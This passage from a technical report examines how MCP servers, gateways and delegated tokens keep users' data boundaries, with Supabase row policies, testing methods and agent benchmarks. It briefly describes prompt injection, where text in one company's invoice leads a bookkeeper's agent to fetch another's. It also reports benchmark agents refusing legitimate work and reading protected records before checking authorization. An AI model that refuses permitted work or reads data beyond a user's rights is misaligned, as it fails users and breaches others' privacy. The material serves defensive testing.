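All of these designs require work on each server, but Kumar and colleagues argue for doing most of it once. Their company's teams had built dozens of MCP servers, some with no authentication, others with one API key shared by all callers, and a few with full OAuth. When an employee left, someone had to contact every team to remove that person's access. To find out who had called which tool, investigators had to piece together logs from a dozen systems.

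The company put a gateway in front of all the servers. It signs each caller in through the company's usual sign-in service, finds the right credential for the server they want, and keeps a single log. The servers only have to verify the gateway's tokens, using a shared library.

A program with no human user signs in to the gateway with its own service account, and the gateway adds any backend key the program needs, which an administrator has stored there in advance. The program can't use the sign-in procedures that require a person at a browser, so it can't get a token that names Ana. This design would suit the accounting company's nightly reminder program, because that program has to read all six invoices and its own database login could allow exactly that access.

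Cloudflare's *Service token support for MCP server portals* (2026) describes how an administrator can let a bot reach a server through Cloudflare's portal. The administrator turns off the user sign-in requirement on that server, and the portal uses the administrator's credential instead of a per-user grant. The instructions present this as a server setting, not a bot setting. If so, people who use the same server may also start working with the administrator's rights.

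The hardest case for a gateway is when a person's request has to run under a service account because the backend accepts nothing else. Kumar and colleagues' gateway first checks that the person is entitled to use the account, and it logs both identities. They call this check "the control that makes this flow safe". It stops an employee with no business in the invoice system from using its account, but Ana and Ben are both entitled to use the invoice service, so both pass. The database then receives two identical queries from `invoice_server`, and Ana and Ben each get six invoices.

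The gateway can't correct this. Ana's call has no arguments to inspect, and the gateway could filter the returned rows only if it had its own copy of the staff list and the rule about companies. Kumar and colleagues accept this limit. In their design, the gateway decides whether someone may reach a tool, and the backend decides whether they may touch the data. This works when the credential that the gateway forwards names Ana. Under a shared service account, the backend checks the service account's permissions, as their table of checks confirms, and no component checks whether Ana may access the data.

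Their paper is an account of experience and contains no measurements. It doesn't count access failures before and after the gateway or test whether two users of one server get different rows. The main evidence of benefit is an anecdote about a security review, in which one query of the gateway's log was enough to show what every agent had done on behalf of every user in the past month. This is a good argument for central logging but has little bearing on access boundaries. Obot's gateway also showed that one mistake in such a layer can affect every server behind it.

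### Whether an agent should have all of its user's rights

Most of these designs let an agent do whatever its user can do. In Kumar and colleagues' gateway, the agent inherits the user's role and never exceeds it. Supabase's version of Enterprise-Managed Authorization, released in August (Supabase, 2026), gives each employee's agent "nothing more than they'd already have signing in directly", which closely matches the definition of boundary preservation. This approach is also easy to administer, because the company has already decided what each employee may do and nobody has to predict what a task will need.

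Cleo, the bookkeeper who works for both companies, shows what is wrong with stopping there. Her identity can reach the database intact, and a note on one of company A's invoices can still lead her agent to fetch company B's. Surapani and colleagues hold that in a well-formed system authority shrinks as it passes from the person to the agent and on to any sub-agents. Write T for what Cleo has delegated for the task at hand. Her agent should then stay within

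D(Cleo) ∩ T,

that is, within what she may do and has also handed over. For a summary of company A's invoices, T would contain only those three, and the database would return nothing for company B.

The difficulty is in writing T down where a database can use it. Supabase offers one way. Its access tokens include a `client_id` when an outside application obtained them for the user, and a row policy can read it. Suppose the accounting company ran on Supabase and wanted to keep large invoices away from agents:

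```sql
CREATE POLICY agents_small_only ON invoices
  AS RESTRICTIVE FOR SELECT
  USING ((auth.jwt() ->> 'client_id') IS NULL
         OR amount < 2000);
```

When Ana signs in to the application herself, her token has no `client_id` and she sees all three of her invoices. Her agent sees only invoices 101 and 103. The policy must be `RESTRICTIVE`, so that every row has to pass it as well, because another ordinary policy could only add rows. One of Supabase's examples, "OAuth clients cannot access payment info", is an ordinary policy, so it keeps agents out only if no other policy lets them in. Supabase also warns that OAuth scopes don't limit access to its databases, so existing policies that check only the user give every approved agent the user's full rights.

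With reduced rights, Ana's agent answers her original question by adding up only the two invoices it can see, and tells her the total is 1,280 when it is 4,380. Nothing marks the answer as incomplete, so the tool would have to state that its results include only invoices under 2,000, and the agent would have to pass that on to Ana.

A `client_id` identifies an application, and Cleo uses the same application for both companies, so the `client_id` can't distinguish between them. To limit her agent to company A for one task, she would need a token for that task, and someone or something would have to choose its limits. The model is a poor choice once it has started reading invoices, because the text it reads could influence the limits it sets. Cleo could choose them herself, but she would have to answer another question before every task.

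Supabase also promised in 2025 to offer access tokens with permissions at the level of tools and data, for developers who manage projects rather than for an application's customers. The first version, which Supabase (2026) began offering to a small group in August, didn't work with its MCP server, so developers who connected an agent still had to give it a token with their account's full access. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) reports that the server has accepted the new tokens since their general release on 6 October and checks their permissions on every tool call.

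The tool-level half of the promise is thus complete. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* lists the permission that each MCP tool requires. The data-level half covers only projects and kinds of resource. A token can allow reading one project's database but not its logs, but no permission limits access to particular rows within the database. Full-access tokens still exist and cover even projects that the developer creates later. Supabase had also planned a "production mode" to lock down risky behaviour around real customer data, but its project page does not list one among the server's options. The options listed are a read-only mode, a limit to one project and a choice of tool groups.

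A token with narrow permissions can also gain wider access through an operation that seems harmless. Supabase lets developers try out changes on a development branch, a separate copy of a project, and then merge them into production. Firerun's *Supabase Branch Merges Now Fail With Development-Only Tokens* (2026) explains that until 12 November, a token with permission only for development branches could perform the merge and so write to production. A scoped token now needs permission to write to production before it can merge through the API or the MCP server.

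### Consent, accounts and revocation

Per-user grants require the most consent prompts. If 200 employees each use five services, they have to approve 1,000 connections in total. Token exchange removes the second prompt, which Kumar and colleagues call redundant, for people who have already signed in. Oracle's worked example switches consent off for the client. With Supabase's enterprise sign-in, an administrator authorizes the connection once for everybody.

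A prompt also lets Ana refuse, or see what she is handing over. Supabase's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Authentication* recommends explicit approval for every MCP client, with the client's name, the scopes it requests and a way to revoke access. Which approach is right depends on whose data it is. Company A owns its invoices, so it can reasonably decide for Ana. That argument is much weaker when customers connect their own accounts to an agent that has nothing to do with their employer.

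Grants and exchanged tokens help only if the backend accepts a token for each user. Kumar and colleagues mention an automation system that accepts only a single static API key. A closed product with one key can't make up for missing accounts by reading a name from the transaction, as a database can, so the integration layer has to enforce each user's limits itself. Some products are adding individual access. In June, Supabase's *Developer Update* (2026) previewed temporary database access for developers, with an administrator assigning each person a database role and an expiry date.

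Suppose Ana leaves company A. The policy on `invoices` looks her up in `staff` for every query, so her agent gets nothing once someone deletes her entry, even if her token is still valid. If the token itself contained "company A" and the policy read that, she would keep her access until the token expired. The sample token in Supabase's documentation lasts an hour. Swanson's roles also come from the token, so a change of role takes effect only when the user gets a new token. It is safer to take only the person's identity from the token and look up their rights in the backend, though this adds a lookup to each query. According to Firerun, Supabase does this for its scoped tokens by checking the owner's current role on each request.

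A server that stores a separate grant for Ana may still hold it months after she last used the service. The grant should no longer work if the accounting application has closed her account, but if she has only stopped using the agent, it keeps working until she or the server's operator revokes it. Kumar and colleagues count central revocation among the gateway's advantages, but their gateway also caches tokens to spare other systems repeated checks. How quickly a revocation takes effect then depends on how long the gateway relies on its cache, and they give no figure for that.

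## Testing that a boundary survives the layer

One forgotten setting or badly cached token can break the access boundary in any of these designs, so the accounting company needs to test the server it runs. Developers usually test by signing in as one user, calling `list_invoices` on a small test database and checking that the expected invoices come back. Suppose they run this test against three servers: a correct one, one that uses a shared login with access to everything, and one that keeps using the first caller's login.

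| Test | Correct server | Shared login | First caller's login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only company A's invoices exist, and Ana calls | 101, 103, 105 | 101, 103, 105 | 101, 103, 105 |
| Both companies' invoices exist, and Ana calls | 101, 103, 105 | All six | 101, 103, 105 |
| Both exist, and Ben calls after Ana | 102, 104, 106 | All six | 101, 103, 105 |

With one user and one tenant, all three servers give the same answer. Adding company B's invoices reveals the problem with the shared login. The third server's fault appears only when Ben calls, and a test that just counts his rows will still miss it.

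### Two users and two routes

The most direct published check is in the MCP Server Security Standard's *MCP-AUTHZ-01 — OAuth Token Delegation*. User A signs in, gets a token and reads their own resource, which should succeed. A then tries to read a resource that belongs to user B, and the server should refuse with status code 403. The tester also looks for the server code that takes the user's identity from the token and filters database queries by it.

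This test would catch a tool that fetches any invoice by number. It works less well for `list_invoices`, which takes no arguments, so Ana can't ask for invoice 102 by number. Company B's rows would appear in the response to a request that should succeed, so the tester has to read that response as well as check for a refusal. Under row-level security, a correct refusal leaves invoice 102 out of the result instead of returning a 403. Because user A makes every request in the test, a server that keeps using the first caller's login can still pass.

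*Securing the Agent* (2026) tests document search with more callers, using three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) that have 100 documents each. The tenants' topics overlap by a controlled amount, so one tenant's search can plausibly match another's documents. The test covers four configurations, with the search on the client or the server side, and with or without an access check. Each configuration gets 300 authorized queries, 100 per tenant, and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user searching for engineering documents.

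The study defines two measures. The cross-tenant leakage rate is the share of probes that return at least one unauthorized piece of a document. The authorization violation rate is the share of all calls that return unauthorized data. The second can reveal a fault that the first misses. Suppose a finance user calls first and the server then uses finance's login for everyone. If all the probes come from finance users, they find no engineering documents and the leakage rate is zero. But ordinary queries from engineering and legal users now return finance's documents, and those calls count towards the violation rate.

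In both procedures the tester decides in advance who should see what. Boundary preservation instead compares the layer with the backend's own decisions, which may include exceptions the tester doesn't know about. The advisory on mcp-memory-service contains a small published example, with tests that tried the same read-only token on both routes.

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) uses *differential testing*, which gives the same input to two or more systems and looks for different results, to check whether controls on different paths reach the same decision under one policy. It also accounts for what each path can't express. For example, a gateway that sees only a call without arguments can't apply a rule about rows. The paper assumes that every path has a control. Another tool it describes, guardscope, tests that assumption by classifying executed actions as checked, bypassed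 or prevented.

Testing whether L(u) ⊆ D(u) requires signing in as each user, recording what the backend returns directly, and comparing it with what the same user gets through the MCP server. None of the procedures above does all of this, and there seems to be no published procedure that does.

### Requests that the server should refuse

PortSwigger's guide teaches testers to send requests directly to an MCP server with the company's web-testing software, instead of asking an agent to make them. It covers hidden tools, which a server leaves off a user's tool list but still runs when that user calls them. The Kubernetes server had this fault. The guide also covers authentication that fails open and session identifiers that a server accepts as proof of identity.

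Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* documents a scanner test for the last of these. On every request, the server should require both the session identifier and the token or cookie that created the session. If the tester sends Ana's session identifier with no token, a server built on the flawed Python SDK may refuse the request only because nobody has signed in. The flaw shows when the request combines Ana's identifier with Ben's valid token. Bright Security describes the danger as an intruder who has "no password, token, or cookie of their own", but a server that passes a test for that case may still accept Ana's identifier with Ben's token.

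The session flaw in Grafana's MCP server, by contrast, concerned identifiers that the server had never issued, as the title of Pillar Security's *Valid but Never Issued* indicates. Replaying a genuine identifier might not reveal it.

A credential should also stop working when its session ends. Bright Security's *MCP Lack of Session Invalidation* tests whether a server still accepts a session's identifier after confirming that it has deleted the session. None of the published flaws in the earlier sections is of this kind. Both session tests now matter mainly for servers that still support MCP versions from before July 2026.

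A test with missing information should check whether the server fails closed, meaning that it refuses the call. Baig and colleagues asked this as one of eight questions when they evaluated tenant isolation using a commercial property-management system. They also loaded the production schema into a local MySQL database, sent calls from an MCP client, and saw MySQL refuse access to the underlying tables. A refusal from the database is better evidence than one from the MCP server, because the database still refuses access if another tool in the server lacks the check.

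Some layers have no backend rule to compare with. A server that reads files on its own machine, for example, may have only a description of what each tool is for. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) presents a tool, MCP-FSD, that uses the description and the server's configuration to infer which files a tool should reach. It then tests the server with planted fake credentials and records the bytes that come back. Using planted credentials avoids disputes over whether a returned secret was supposed to be there. But MCP-FSD tests against a limit it has inferred, so a violation doesn't show that a user crossed a backend's access boundary.

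OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, has so far written more about building MCP servers than about testing them. Its 2026 guide, *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development*, covers authorization and session isolation. According to *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, a summary by the security vendor Bastion, the OWASP guide tells developers to strictly isolate users and sessions in multi-tenant systems, clean up when a session ends, and bind each session to a validated user and client. Another vendor's version, FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist*, adds testing instructions and treats isolation failures as a reason not to deploy. OWASP's separate list of the ten main MCP risks is still in beta and pilot testing.

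### Timing, transports and versions

HelpMeTest's *Multi-Tenant SaaS Testing* lists three ways a shared application can leak data between customers. A query can lack its tenant filter, a customer can guess another customer's identifiers, or one request's context can leak into another in code that handles several at once. A tester can look for the first two by sending one request at a time, but testing for the third requires overlapping requests from two tenants.

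The TypeScript SDK has this kind of flaw, so a test that waits for each answer before sending the next request will always pass. Even a test that sends both requests together may need many repetitions before they collide, and a clean run could mean only that the requests never collided.

Transports are easier to cover, because a tester can list them. Padilla's testing tool, Corvus, works over both the current HTTP transport and the older one. It has 34 test modules, 21 of which interact with a running server. Padilla favors live testing, arguing that neither source code nor registry entries can show how a deployed server enforces access. Corvus found 68 reportable vulnerabilities in 414 servers.

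Corvus tests as an outsider without an account, so it can find a server like mcp-pinot that lets strangers in, but not one that mixes up Ana and Ben. Zhou and colleagues used only their own accounts and did not use the tokens they obtained to read or change real users' data. That restraint is right for researchers who test other people's servers, but it leaves tests with two legitimate users largely to the operator, who can create both accounts and all of the data.

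Protocol versions have had less attention than transports. In Google's MCP Toolbox, only the handlers for older protocol versions ignored scopes, so a tester using an up-to-date client would have seen correct refusals every time. None of the procedures above includes repeating each check under every version a server accepts.

### Inspecting the database's rules

The checks so far observe behaviour. An auditor can also read the database's access rules directly, which takes minutes and covers every table.

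*One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security* (Naryzhnykh, 2026), a post on the Percona community blog, describes an audit of this kind. Naryzhnykh takes over Supabase-backed applications that people have built with AI tools such as Lovable and Bolt. The example in the post is a demonstration task tracker, with policies Naryzhnykh wrote by hand to copy what those tools generate. Row-level security is on for all five tables.

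However, several of the read policies have the condition `true`, which holds for every row, so they filter nothing. Another policy lets any signed-in user add any row to the list of project members, presumably including one that makes them a member. An administrator who checked only whether row-level security was on would miss these problems, because it is on for all five tables.

According to CVE-2025-48757, which Naryzhnykh cites, insufficient row policies in Lovable let people read or write tables of generated sites without signing in. Lovable disputes the entry, saying each customer is responsible for protecting their own application's data. Whoever is right, comparing the layer with the backend wouldn't find this fault, because the backend itself allows the access and a layer that passes it on preserves the boundary.

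Other published audits check more than the policies. *safegres*, an open-source auditor, checks whether each table with grants has row-level security and whether the policies cover the granted operations. It also flags risky conditions, including `true` and logic that lets a role or a session setting bypass a rule. Abbi Labs' *Supabase RLS policy checker* provides a read-only query that collects policies and grants without reading any rows. It records whether each table's owner is subject to the policies and whether each view uses the querying user's rights. By default, a PostgreSQL view uses its owner's rights, so it can return rows that the policies would otherwise hide.

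Abbi Labs also points out that outside scanners, including its own, can safely test only reads, because a successful write test would change somebody's data. Inspecting the policies alongside live scans reveals holes in write access too.

For Ana's invoices, what an audit finds depends on how the developer gave `invoice_server` access. If a second policy lets the login read everything, its condition is `true` and the audit will flag it. If the login has `BYPASSRLS` or owns the table, the audit will find only the `own_company` policy, which is correct. An auditor who also lists the roles will see which ones are exempt, but the database's catalogue of tables and policies doesn't record which login is in the MCP server's configuration file.

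### Which check finds which flaw

For each check, the table lists one flaw that the check should have exposed, judging by the published descriptions. Nobody has reported running the checks against these flaws as a set.

| Check | Source | Flaw it should expose | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user requests another's object | MCP Server Security Standard | NocoDB, attachments | The path of a file in another base |
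| Several tenants query one server | *Securing the Agent* | Terraform, stateless mode | A second tenant who calls after the first |
| One policy on several paths | *One Policy, Four Interception Points* | mcp-memory-service | The same read-only token on both routes |
| Call to a hidden tool | PortSwigger | mcp-server-kubernetes | The tool's name |
| Session identifier without its owner's token | Bright Security | Terraform, stateful mode | An identifier from another user's session |
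| Authentication that fails open | PortSwigger | n8n-MCP, operator's key | A request without the customer's headers |
| Call from a stranger | Padilla | mcp-pinot | Network access only |
| Context leaking between requests | HelpMeTest | TypeScript SDK | Requests that overlap |
| Prompt injection probes | *Securing the Agent* | Supabase ticket | A model that follows the injected text |
| Audit of row policies | Naryzhnykh | Lovable, CVE-2025-48757 | Permission to read the policies |
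| Every protocol version | None of these | MCP Toolbox | An older version number |
| Change from one customer to many | None of these | n8n-MCP, default copies | Data from before the change |
| Safety lookups for each user | None of these | GitHub, lockdown mode | Two users with different repositories |

Two of the matches are loose. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* compares controls on an agent's actions rather than a REST route with an MCP endpoint, though the same idea applies. In the n8n-MCP case, the missing headers were the ones that carry the key for the customer's n8n system, whereas a test for failing open would more naturally omit the caller's own login.

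The flaws in the last two rows of the table are hard to test for. A tester who starts with a fresh multi-tenant server would miss the smaller n8n-MCP flaw, because that server has no old copies to find. The GitHub server's fault affected only which text it treated as trusted, so a test that looks for someone else's records would find nothing wrong. Asana isn't in the table because the company hasn't published the cause.

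### Benchmarks of access control in agents

The 2025 survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* identifies role-based access as a particular difficulty in testing agents for companies, because what an agent may retrieve depends on who is using it. Newer benchmarks address this difficulty, but most test whether the model respects access rules rather than whether the integration layer enforces them.

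*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) pairs scenarios in which the same request calls for different actions depending on whether the person making it is authorized. The agent has to find that out from the company's systems. The benchmark checks the state of the system for unauthorized reads and actions, and it also requires the agent to finish legitimate work, so an agent that refuses everything or obeys everyone does badly.

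On 100 challenge tasks, the best of 11 model configurations had a paired success rate of 59.8%. Some models refused legitimate work, and others read protected records before checking whether they were allowed to. For example, an agent might open a payroll file to find out whether Ana may see it. Such premature reads made up 78.3% of all violations in the unauthorized scenarios. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already gathered enough evidence.

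The premature reads are possible only because the agent can open records that the user isn't allowed to open. If the backend applied Ana's own rights, it would refuse the read no matter what the model did. *DEPUTYBENCH* is good evidence against relying on the model to enforce access, but a high score wouldn't show that a layer preserves users' access boundaries.

*GROUND* (2026) tests a case closer to the invoice table. It gives one model 100 questions about business data and varies only the information and rules the model works with. The model should query a database for 82 of the questions and abstain on the other 18.

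| What the model had | Questions that violated row-level security |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 78% |
| Retrieved descriptions of the tables | 53% |
| Exact definitions of the business terms | 35% |
| *GROUND*, with an enforced access policy | 0% |

In the third condition, the model used the right measures and filters but still leaked data between tenants on about a third of the questions. The result concerns accuracy as well as security, because a query can be what the user asked for and still return another company's rows. The zero leak rate under *GROUND* is less surprising, since *GROUND* enforces the rule that the other three conditions leave to the model.

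Other benchmarks would miss the difference between Ana and Ben. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) adds roles to two established collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and checks whether models refuse queries that a role doesn't permit. Fixed rules decide what is permitted, so the scoring doesn't depend on judgement. But the permissions cover tables and columns, while Ana and Ben are both allowed to read every column of `invoices` and differ only in which rows they can read.

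*SudoBench* (2026) puts an agent to work for an invented consulting firm that has restricted personnel and finance files and a confidential folder for each client. In two of its four conditions, every tool result carries a label showing its source and whether that source is authenticated. These conditions test how the model uses evidence about identity when it is available.

According to *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven gateways on task completion, efficient use of tools and resistance to attacks. It concludes that the gateway critically affects the whole system's performance and security, and that evaluations should cover it together with the agent's other components. An operator therefore can't rely on a gateway's score from somebody else's installation.

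### What a passed test leaves open

A test covers only the users, objects and timings that somebody tried. If one request in a hundred leaked at random, 300 probes would all miss the leak about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If one in a thousand leaked, they would miss it 74% of the time. Real faults seldom occur at random. A tool that lacks a check will leak on every call that the check should have blocked, and 300 probes of a different tool won't reveal it. A server with 20 tools, two transports and four protocol versions has 160 combinations to test for each user, not counting timing.

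Tests that go through a model are also hard to repeat. Siu and colleagues formally model an agent's next action as a random sample that depends on the prompt, the agent's memory and what has happened so far. The same request can therefore lead to different tool calls on different runs. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of security rules in MCP-style systems, notes that a live model may never attempt the injected action under test. The test then passes even though the layer refused nothing.

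Calling the server directly avoids this problem. A test program can make the call that a model might make once in a thousand conversations, and repeat it after every change to the code. This shows whether Ana can get six invoices, because the result doesn't depend on who or what chose the arguments. The Supabase case still requires trials with a model.

Checking each call separately can also miss a leak caused by several calls that are each harmless alone. *MCPHunt* (2026) measures how agents carry credentials from one place to another when nobody is attacking them. In its opening example, an agent moves a project between directories and copies the configuration files too, including the keys to other services. If Ben can read the new directory but couldn't read the old one, he gains access to the keys, even though the person who asked for the move had the right to perform every read and write.

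No published study appears to have measured what share of boundary faults any of these tests catches. Huang and colleagues' figures of 90% to 92% measure how well a tool recognised the authorization behaviour of code in a sample of 100 projects. When the code was unclear, the tool made a live call and treated success without an authorization failure as a sign that the server wasn't checking the caller. Ana's call to `list_invoices` should succeed, so this method can't show whether it returned three invoices or six. To measure detection, researchers would need a collection of servers with known faults, which they could build from the published flaws.

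Logs can show what happened outside the tests if they record the right person. FlowHunt's checklist tells testers to check the backend's logs to verify that requests arrive "with server credentials, not user credentials". This can catch servers that forward the client's token, which MCP forbids. But a server that queries everything as `invoice_server` also passes, even though Ana still gets company B's invoices. A server that exchanged Ana's token for a new one in her name might seem to fail, unless the tester knows to look for the `act` entry that identifies the server.

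If the log contains only the service account, nobody can tell whose question led to which query. Huang and colleagues describe servers that sign in to services such as Slack once, with powerful credentials, and reuse that sign-in for every caller. In those services, an intruder's requests look the same as normal use. A log that records both the person and the service account, as Kumar and colleagues' gateway does, lets an investigator ask why Ana's request read invoice 102. Even that log wouldn't reveal a mix-up like the TypeScript SDK's unless it also recorded who received each answer.
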